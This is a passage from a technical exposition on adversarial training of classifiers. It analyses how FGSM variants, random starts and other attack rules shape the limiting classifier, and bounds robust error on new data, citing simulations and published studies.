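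An attack that changes only a small share of the inputs can still lead to the same limit as the full attack. In the example with 10,000 inputs at ε = 0.5, the attack takes 0.5 from the strong input, which leaves (k − 1)/2 of the ℓ1 budget for the weak ones. The weak inputs add up to 99.99, so the attack removes them all on average once k is at least 201, about 2% of the inputs. The limit then has a margin of 1, as it does under the full attack. With k = 1 the margin is 0.015, and with k = 101 it is still only 0.020, about the same as after clean training.

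### Perturbations that vanish as the loss falls

Some attacks add a multiple a of the raw gradient to the input, without taking signs or normalising. With the exponential loss, this subtracts a·c_i·w from the signed example, where c_i = exp(−z_i·w). Clipping to the ball limits the perturbation's size but doesn't keep it from shrinking. As the weights grow, c_i decreases exponentially in ‖w‖_2, so the perturbation's size before clipping, a·c_i·‖w‖_2, tends to zero.

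Training should then return to the clean limit. The attack shifts each example by the vector a c_i w and multiplies the example's coefficient in the gradient by exp(a c_i‖w‖_2²). In clean training, c_i is of order 1/t on the support vectors and ‖w‖_2 is of order ln t, so the two effects change step t by an amount of order (ln t)²/t². These changes have a finite sum, so their effect on the direction of w vanishes as w grows. This argument is heuristic because it assumes the growth rates of clean training and shows only that the attack is too weak to disturb them.

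On the running dataset, the attack quickly disappears along the clean training path. With a = 1, one raw gradient step moves z_1 by about 0.026 at time 10³ and by 0.00007 at time 10⁶. Ten steps make the perturbation only about ten times as large. The limit is (2, 1) whatever radius the user sets.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained neural networks with perturbations proportional to the gradient and found that these regularised much less than FGSM. They suggested that such examples might be easier to fit. The shrinking gradient is one possible reason.

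Rounding can cause the same problem for FGSM. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) observes that scaling up a classifier shrinks the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss towards zero on correctly classified points. In finite precision the gradient becomes exactly zero, and the projected gradient attack gets stuck.

If the code computes the logistic gradient as the predicted probability minus one, the result rounds to zero in single precision once z_i·w passes about 17. On the running dataset at ε = 1/4, both examples reach that point by about time 3 × 10⁴. The attack then returns no perturbation and the weights stop changing, although the exact attack would still produce a usable gradient. On a linear classifier, computing the perturbation directly from w, or using the gradient of the score w·x instead of the loss, avoids this problem.

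### Random starts

A popular variant of FGSM first moves every coordinate by a random amount η_j, uniform between −ε and ε. It then takes one sign step of size a and clips the result to the ball. On a linear classifier, coordinate j moves in the harmful direction by

s_j = min(η_j + a, ε).

With the commonly recommended step a = 1.25ε, s_j equals ε with probability a/(2ε) = 0.625 and has mean a − a²/(4ε) ≈ 0.859ε.

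Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that the random start reduces the expected Euclidean size of the perturbation. At ε = 8/255, the reduced size matches that of an FGSM step of about 7/255. In their experiments, plain FGSM with that shorter step was about as robust as FGSM with the random start (45.4% against 45.6%), so the randomness contributed little.

A linear classifier trained long enough converges to the limit for the full radius ε, not the one for 0.859ε, because the exponential loss gives most weight to the most harmful draws, and these reach the full radius.

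To see this, let G(w) be the expected exponential loss over the random starts and F(w) the loss under the exact attack of radius ε. No draw does more harm than the exact attack. With d inputs, a draw does exactly as much harm with probability at least 0.625^d. Hence

0.625^d F(w) ≤ G(w) ≤ F(w).

All draws stay inside the ball, so −ln G rises by at least γ(ε) per unit of distance, by the same argument as for a set S. With a start at zero and very small steps, the robust margin of w at the full radius is then at least

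γ(ε) − (ln n + 0.47d)/‖w‖_2,

where 0.47 is −ln 0.625. The last term vanishes as the weights grow, and training converges to u(ε).

This derivation is heuristic because it replaces the fresh draw at each step with an average over all draws. In a run of t steps, an event of probability 0.625^d is unlikely to occur until t is of order 1.6^d. The bound gives the same delay for gradient descent with a constant step size, where ‖w‖_2 grows like ln t/γ(ε). The delay is negligible for two inputs, where 1.6^d is 2.56, but for 100 inputs 1.6^d is about 2.6 × 10²⁰.

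In high dimension, the average draw therefore matters much more in practice than the worst one. Suppose the data is a single signed example with 500 inputs of 1 and 500 of 0.5, and ε is 0.4. When the loss has fallen to 10⁻⁸, the largest weight is only about 0.05, and the attack's harm varies by about 0.1 from draw to draw. Training still behaves as if the radius were 0.859ε, or 0.344. The ratio of the small weights to the large ones is about 0.24, compared with 0.17 in the eventual limit.

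Pure noise, which moves every coordinate by +ε or −ε at random, is a more extreme case. The worst draw has probability 2^(−d), and by the same argument training should eventually converge to u(ε). But the noise doesn't reduce the margin on average, so for a long time training behaves like clean training.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with such noise, and it misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. The error rate on these examples was 90.4% after training with uniform noise between −ε and ε, and 89.4% after training with no noise or attack. Training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%.

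*Make Some Noise* (2022) instead makes the perturbations larger. By default, the method adds uniform noise between −2ε and 2ε to each coordinate, then takes a sign step of size ε without clipping. The paper proves that these perturbations have a larger expected squared length than FGSM perturbations, which have a larger expected squared length than those from the clipped random start.

On a linear classifier, the average harmful shift is exactly ε, so while the weights are small, training resembles training with the exact attack. But individual shifts can reach 3ε, and with the exponential loss, the largest shifts dominate the loss as the weights grow. On the running dataset at ε = 0.2, the largest shift is 0.6, which exceeds γ_∞ = 0.5, so the expected loss has a finite minimiser at about w = (10, 2.7) and the weights stop growing.

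If Ka is at least 2ε, the sign steps move every coordinate to the harmful side of the ball wherever it started, so the random start has no effect and the attack is exact.

### Scale invariance

A perturbation rule is scale-invariant if multiplying all the weights by a positive constant leaves the perturbations unchanged. In *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Lv (also published as Lyu) and Zhu (2022) studied homogeneous networks under four such rules: FGSM, its ℓ2 counterpart, and projected gradient attacks in both norms. When training takes infinitesimal steps, the parameters converge in direction to a KKT point of the problem of maximising the margin on the attacked examples.

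Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformed Low-Rank Parameterization Can Help Robust Generalization for Tensor Neural Networks*, wrote out the corresponding problem for a type of network that processes several data channels together. Let W stand for all the weights, f for the network's output and δ_i(W) for the perturbation of x_i. The problem is

minimise ½‖W‖_2² subject to y_i f(x_i + δ_i(W); W) ≥ 1 for every i.

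The analysis assumes that the loss on the attacked examples at some point falls low enough for the network to fit all of them. The perturbation is part of the constraint and depends on the weights W, so the limit depends partly on which attack training uses.

Scale invariance matters because the weights grow without bound. Under a scale-invariant rule, the perturbations depend only on the direction of the weights, so they can settle when the direction does. FGSM is scale-invariant because the sign of the gradient does not depend on its length. The raw gradient attack is not, and its perturbations keep shrinking after the direction has settled. With a random start, each draw gives a scale-invariant rule, but the rule changes at every step.

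Lv and Zhu also proved that the product of the weight matrices in a deep linear network converges to the max-margin direction of the original data. This agrees with the earlier result for ℓ2 attacks on a linear classifier. It does not cover ℓ∞ attacks, which can change the limit. A 2025 paper by the same researchers extends the analysis using a generalised margin. Feng and Paudice list both papers among those that require step sizes exponentially small in the dimension.

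### Rules that come from no convex set

For a linear classifier, scale invariance leads to a condition that any limit should meet. Let δ_i(w) be the amount that the rule subtracts from z_i. If w converges in direction to ū, then

ū is the Euclidean max-margin direction of the fixed dataset z_i − δ_i(ū).

Once the classifier's direction settles, the perturbations do too, and training continues like clean training on fixed data. This argument is heuristic because it assumes that the direction converges and that the remaining small changes in the perturbations have no lasting effect.

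If the rule is exact for a convex set S, only one direction meets the condition. Let s be the worst perturbation in S for ū. For any unit vector v,

min_i z_i·v − h(v) ≤ min_i (z_i − s)·v ≤ min_i (z_i − s)·ū = min_i z_i·ū − h(ū).

The first inequality holds because s·v is at most h(v), and the second because ū is the max-margin direction of the perturbed data. So ū must be the robust max-margin direction of S.

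Other rules can have several fixed points. One such rule changes only the coordinate with the smallest weight in absolute value, by ε in the harmful direction. It lowers z_i·w by ε min_j |w_j|, which is not a convex function of w, so no convex set produces this rule. If z_2 = (1/2, 1/2) is the only example and ε is 0.2, the limit depends on which weight is larger at the start. If the first is larger, every step adds a multiple of (0.5, 0.3), so it stays larger and the limit direction is (5, 3). If the second is larger, the limit direction is (3, 5).

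On the full running dataset, the same rule has a single fixed point. When training starts from zero, the first weight is the larger one after one step and remains so. The attacked examples are then (0.5, 0.05) and (0.5, 0.3) at every later step, and training converges to (10, 1). This limit has an attack-norm margin of 0.477, compared with 0.464 for the exact attack at the same radius. A weaker attack can therefore produce a more robust classifier, because the limit depends on where the perturbations move the examples as well as on how much they raise the loss.

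One can look for a fixed point by computing the max-margin direction of the attacked data, recomputing the attack for that direction, and repeating. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* relates adversarial training to this kind of alternation, in which an attacker and a defender take turns choosing their best response.

The alternation can cycle even when gradient descent converges. On the running dataset under FGSM at ε = 0.3, the response to (2, 1) is (1, 0). At (1, 0) the second weight is zero, so FGSM does not perturb the second coordinate, and the next response is (4, 5). The response to (4, 5) is (1, 0) again. Gradient descent with small steps avoids this cycle because its second weight stays positive, at about 5.5, while the first grows.

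When the attack rule is unfamiliar, it is therefore safer to run the training and then compute z_i·w − ε‖w‖_p for each example. This is the example's exact worst-case margin under the final classifier, whatever attack the training used.

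## Whether the limiting classifier is robust on new data

The margins considered so far are measured on the training examples, but the robust error is what matters in use. It is the share of new examples that the classifier gets wrong under the worst attack of radius ε. For a linear classifier, this is the probability that a new signed example z has z·w ≤ ε‖w‖_p, so one can estimate it from held-out examples without running an attack. The classifier with the largest training margin need not have the lowest robust error, because the margin depends only on the few training examples nearest the boundary.

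### Margin and error can disagree

Suppose that signed examples equal a mean μ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. Then z·w has mean μ·w and standard deviation ‖w‖_2, so the robust error is

Φ(−(μ·w − ε‖w‖_p) / ‖w‖_2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The fraction is the robust margin of a dataset whose only example is μ. The best direction for new data is therefore u(ε) for that one-point dataset. Training doesn't know μ and has to work with a sample instead.

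Even with μ known, a large attack-norm margin isn't enough. Let μ be the earlier example with one input of 1 and 9,999 inputs of 0.01, under an ℓ∞ attack:

| Direction | Attack-norm margin of μ | Robust error at ε = 0.005 | Robust error at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean limit, proportional to μ | 0.020 | 14.5% | 24.2% |
| u(0.005) | 0.029 | 13.3% | 18.8% |
| strong input only | 1 | 16.0% | 16.1% |

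At ε = 0.005, the classifier with by far the largest attack-norm margin has the highest robust error, because it gives no weight to 9,999 weak inputs that together help average out the noise. At ε = 0.01, the attack cancels what these inputs contribute, so giving them no weight is best.

With few examples, training can also fit noise that happens to separate the sample, and a larger training radius can make this worse. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) analyses attacks that change only the informative part of the input. For a simple case, let the first coordinate of every signed example be 1 and the others pure Gaussian noise of variance 1. Suppose the noise coordinates alone separate the training examples with Euclidean margin g, along a unit vector v. If the attack may change only the first coordinate, training at a radius r below 1 converges to the direction (1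 − r, gv). On new examples v is useless, and the robust error at radius ε is

Φ(−(1 − r)(1 − ε)/g).

When there are about twice as many noise coordinates as examples, g is about 1. The robust error at ε = 0.5 is then 31% after clean training and 40% after adversarial training at the same radius. The attack makes the informative input appear less useful during training, so the classifier relies more on the noise.

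Running adversarial training to its limit can also increase robust error on new data. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) compares the robust max-margin classifier with the one obtained by adding a Euclidean penalty on the weights to the same adversarial problem. In high dimensions, the penalised classifier has lower robust error, even if every training label is correct.

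### Bounds for small ℓ1 and small ℓ2 norm

Tsilivis and colleagues bound the robust error of the limits of coordinate descent and gradient descent. They assume that some true weights w⋆ classify every possible example correctly under every attack of radius ε. For an ℓ∞ attack and n training examples, each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

coordinate descent: (2/√n) ‖w⋆‖_1 (X_∞ √(2 ln 2d) + ε) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

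gradient descent: (2/√n) ‖w⋆‖_2 (X_2 + ε√d) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

X_∞ and X_2 are the largest ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms among the training inputs. The paper's main text has 1/2 instead of the leading 2, but the proof gives 2. The proof also requires w⋆ to be scaled so that every worst-case product is at least 1. The proposition omits this condition, but without it, shrinking w⋆ could make the first term arbitrarily small.

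The argument uses a measure of how well classifiers of limited norm can fit random labels. An ℓ∞ attack lowers every product by ε‖w‖_1, so it adds to this measure a term proportional to the largest ‖w‖_1 that the norm limit allows. A limit on ‖w‖_2 allows ‖w‖_1 to be up to √d times that limit, which is why the second bound contains the factor √d.

Which bound is smaller depends on how many entries of the inputs and of w⋆ are nonzero. Suppose that nonzero entries are of order 1, and call a vector dense if most of its d entries are nonzero and sparse if only k are. Leaving out constants, the common factor 1/√n and the last term, the bounds are:

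| True weights | Inputs | Small ℓ1 norm | Small ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| dense | dense | d√(ln d) + εd | d + εd |
| sparse | dense | k√(ln d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) |
| dense | sparse | d√(ln d) + εd | √(kd) + εd |
| sparse | sparse | k√(ln d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) |

In the first row, the ℓ2 bound is better by a logarithmic factor at ε = 0, but this advantage shrinks as ε grows. In the second row, a small ℓ1 norm is better even without an attack, and the attack increases its advantage.

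In the third row, a small ℓ2 norm is better even though the attack is ℓ∞. Assuming that the true weights are robust strengthens this conclusion. With sparse inputs, z·w⋆ is at most of order k, while the attack can lower it by order εd. The true weights can therefore be robust only if the radius ε is at most of order k/d, which keeps the term εd at or below order k. For d = 512 and k = 4, the ℓ2 expression is then about 50 and the ℓ1 expression about 1,280.

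In the last row, if we take the expressions at face value with the same d and k, small ℓ2 norm does better until the radius ε reaches about 0.15, and small ℓ1 norm does better at larger radii.

These are upper bounds, so a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. They can also be too large to be informative. For 512 dense inputs and 1,024 examples, the smaller of the two bounds is about 32 at ε = 0, but an error rate can't exceed 1.

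### Simulations with linear classifiers

Tsilivis and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic data with 512 input features and 64 to 1,024 training examples. Dense vectors had standard Gaussian entries, and sparse ones had entries of −1, 0 and 1, mostly 0. The label was the sign of w⋆·x. They compared coordinate descent, gradient descent and, for some of the data, gradient descent on a diagonal network, which also favours small ℓ1 norm. For each dataset they first estimated γ_∞, then trained with a perturbation radius set to a fraction of it and measured the robust error at the same radius on 262,144 new examples.

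They measure the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on the training data minus robust accuracy on new data. Nearly all runs reached 100% robust accuracy on the training data, so the gap is essentially the robust error on new data.

On dense data with dense true weights, the three methods had similar gaps in clean training. In adversarial training at half of γ_∞, gradient descent did much worse than the other two, by more than 20 percentage points when there were few examples. The bounds suggested that the methods would perform about equally here, so they understate how much the choice of method matters. With dense inputs and an average of four nonzero true weights, coordinate descent and the diagonal network were already ahead in clean training, and their lead grew in adversarial training at a quarter of γ_∞. With very sparse inputs and dense true weights, coordinate descent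 did not beat gradient descent even under attack, as predicted in the third row of the table.

The advantage of coordinate descent, averaged over sample sizes, grew as the radius rose from zero to a quarter of γ_∞. It should shrink near γ_∞, where the limits of the two methods become more alike. The published comparison stops at half of γ_∞, so it covers only the beginning of that range.

In one case, on dense data with dense true weights after training at half of γ_∞, coordinate descent had a smaller gap than gradient descent under attack but a larger one on unperturbed examples.

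More examples usually mean a smaller γ_∞, so runs with more data also used a smaller attack radius. The fall in robust error with n therefore reflects both the additional data and the weaker attacks. The comparison between methods is still fair, because they all used the same radius at each sample size.

Training also stopped early, when the worst-case loss reached 10⁻³. When training starts at zero and takes small steps, the duality argument for steepest descent guarantees only a fraction ln(1000)/(ln(1000) + ln n) of the largest possible margin at that loss with n examples, which is 62% for 64 examples and 50% for 1,024. The simulations therefore compare classifiers that are still approaching their limits, and the limits themselves could differ by more or less.

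### Tests on handwritten digits

The same researchers tested whether the choice of optimiser also matters for neural networks, which they trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They compared gradient descent with sign descent and left out coordinate descent because it is too slow for large models.

The first network had one hidden layer and no intercepts, and it classified images as 2s or 7s. With 250 training images and no attack, gradient descent and sign descent reached about the same test accuracy. With ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.2, both methods reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images, but sign descent was 4.11 percentage points more accurate on attacked test images, averaged over three runs. Robust test accuracy fell late in training only with gradient descent.

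In convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, gradient descent instead had the higher robust accuracy. The difference was largest with few images and large radii.

These tests limit what one can infer about networks from linear classifiers. One would not choose sign descent to train a linear classifier against ℓ∞ attacks, yet it did better in one kind of network and worse in another. The tests do support the more general observation that the choice of optimiser matters more when the attack is stronger and examples are scarcer. But they used only three runs per setting. They also measured robustness with an approximate attack of ten gradient steps, so true robust accuracy may be lower than reported.

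### Exact errors in high dimension

For Gaussian inputs, the robust error can be calculated instead of bounded. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues did this in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) for adversarial training with a penalty Σ_j |w_j|^r, in the limit where n and d grow in a fixed ratio. They split the robust error into the clean error and the boundary error, which is the fraction of new examples that the classifier gets right without the attack but wrong with it.

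Under ℓ∞ attacks with few examples per input dimension, r = 1 gives a lower robust error than r = 2, because the boundary error tends to zero with n/d only for r = 1. When n = d and the penalty weight is tuned for each r, the best r falls smoothly from 2 without an attack to 1 under strong attacks. So at moderate attack radii, neither the norm of gradient descent (r = 2) nor that of coordinate descent (r = 1) is ideal. These results are for tuned penalties, whereas unpenalised training corresponds to a penalty weight that tends to zero.

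Robust error also includes attacks that change the correct answer. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate these from consistent attacks, which leave the true score w⋆·x unchanged. An ℓ2 attack of this kind can change the classifier's answer on x exactly when

|w·x| ≤ ε‖w_⊥‖_2,

where w_⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to w⋆. If each input coordinate is Gaussian with variance 1/d, so that inputs have length about 1, the share of vulnerable inputs is

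2Φ(ε√d sin θ) − 1,

where θ is the angle between w and w⋆. With d = 100, ε = 0.1 and θ = 60°, consistent attacks can change the answer on 61% of inputs, and unrestricted attacks on 68%. At θ = 0 the first figure drops to zero and the second stays the same, so even the true weights have a large robust error under the usual definition.

A large training margin does not make θ small. If the true weights come from a continuous distribution, no estimator brings θ to zero at a finite ratio of examples to inputs. More data reduces the error from consistent attacks faster than it reduces the total robust error.

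Adding examples can also make a training set non-separable. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) distinguishes robustly separable from non-separable training sets, depending on their size. Under Gaussian noise, new examples fall arbitrarily close to any boundary, so with enough of them the data is no longer robustly separable at any fixed perturbation radius. The max-margin theory therefore describes such data only while the number of examples is small relative to the number of input dimensions.

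Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, calculates the robust loss on new data throughout training. Each step uses one fresh example from a mixture of two Gaussians and an exact ℓ2 attack. As the dimension d grows, the loss follows a deterministic curve computable from a system of differential equations, including for logistic regression. Training never reuses an example, so there is no fixed training set to separate and the results do not describe the max-margin limit.

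### Fitting wrong labels

In high dimension, training can separate the data even if some labels are wrong, and the limiting classifier then fits the wrong labels too. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, show that this need not harm new predictions, even under attack. With its correct label, a signed example in their model is μ + ξ, where the coordinates of ξ are independent noise with tails no heavier than Gaussian and total variance of order d. At most a share η of the labels is wrong. Their main assumptions are:

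- d is at least a large constant times both n‖μ‖_2² and n² ln(n/δ), where δ is the allowed failure probability;
- ‖μ‖_2² is at least a large constant times both ln(n/δ) and ε‖μ‖_p;
- η is below a small constant, and ε is below both γ_q and a fixed constant;
- gradient descent on the exponential loss starts at zero and takes small steps.

With high probability, the robust error of the limiting classifier is then at most

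η + exp(−c (A − εd^a)²), where A = (‖μ‖_2² − 4ε‖μ‖_p) / ((C + ε)√d),

a is the larger of 1/p − 1/2 and 0, and c and C are constants. This is informative when A exceeds εd^a. The theorem covers every attack norm except ℓ∞.

Wrong labels do little damage because the examples are nearly perpendicular. Each has squared length of order d, while the inner products between them are much smaller. Training can therefore fit a wrongly labelled example along its own noise, with little effect on the others. The examples' coefficients stay within a constant factor of each other, so the few wrongly labelled examples never dominate the gradient, and the correctly labelled majority keeps moving w along μ.

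Each step advances w along μ by at least (‖μ‖_2²/4 − ε‖μ‖_p) times the product of the step size and the current loss, and lengthens w by at most order √d times the same product. Dividing the first bound by the second gives A, up to constants. For finite t, Chen and colleagues subtract a further term of order ‖μ‖_2 ln n/ln t inside the square. That term is unnecessary because both bounds hold at every step, so the guarantee applies from the first step onwards, not only in the max-margin limit.

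For a fixed radius and attack norms up to ℓ2, the bound approaches η as d grows if ‖μ‖_2 grows like d^s with 1/4 < s ≤ 1/2. For q above 2, Chen and colleagues also require ε to be at most of order ‖μ‖_2/d^(1/p), which can be very strict. With d = 10,000, ‖μ‖_2 = 40 and p close to 1, this ratio is about 0.004, whereas erasing a mean spread evenly over all inputs takes a shift of 0.4 per input.

A larger radius ε only weakens the bound, because it reduces the progress along μ, allows w to grow longer in other directions, and strengthens the attack on new examples. If one trains on clean data and attacks only the new examples, the same proof gives a bound that is at least as good. The theorem shows that fitting wrong labels can be harmless under attack, but not that adversarial training improves on clean training.

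The simulations used n = 50 training examples, 10% of them with wrong labels, and input dimensions d of up to 2,500. For ‖μ‖_2 = d^0.3 and d^0.4, robust error fell towards 10%, the share of wrong labels, as d grew. For d^0.2, it fell at first and then rose. The pattern was the same for ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.1 and ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.01, and the classifier fitted every training label in both cases. The theorem requires d to exceed n² by a large factor, but the largest d tested equals n², so the effect seems to extend beyond the proven range.

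Image data can behave differently. In the 2023 published version of their paper, Chen and colleagues adversarially trained a deep network on CIFAR-10 and on a subset of its images to which a fitted Gaussian mixture assigned high probability. On the original images, robust test accuracy fell late in training. On the subset it fell much less, and hardly at all when the task was to tell aeroplanes from cars. This agrees with the theory, but selecting typical images may also have made the task easier.

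For clean training, Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, prove under much weaker assumptions than earlier work needed that max-margin classifiers can fit wrong labels without losing accuracy on new data. Results under attack are more mixed. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes an extension of the positive result to two-layer networks and a negative result for linear regression, where fitting substantial noise makes the model's output more sensitive to its inputs and so raises the error under attack.
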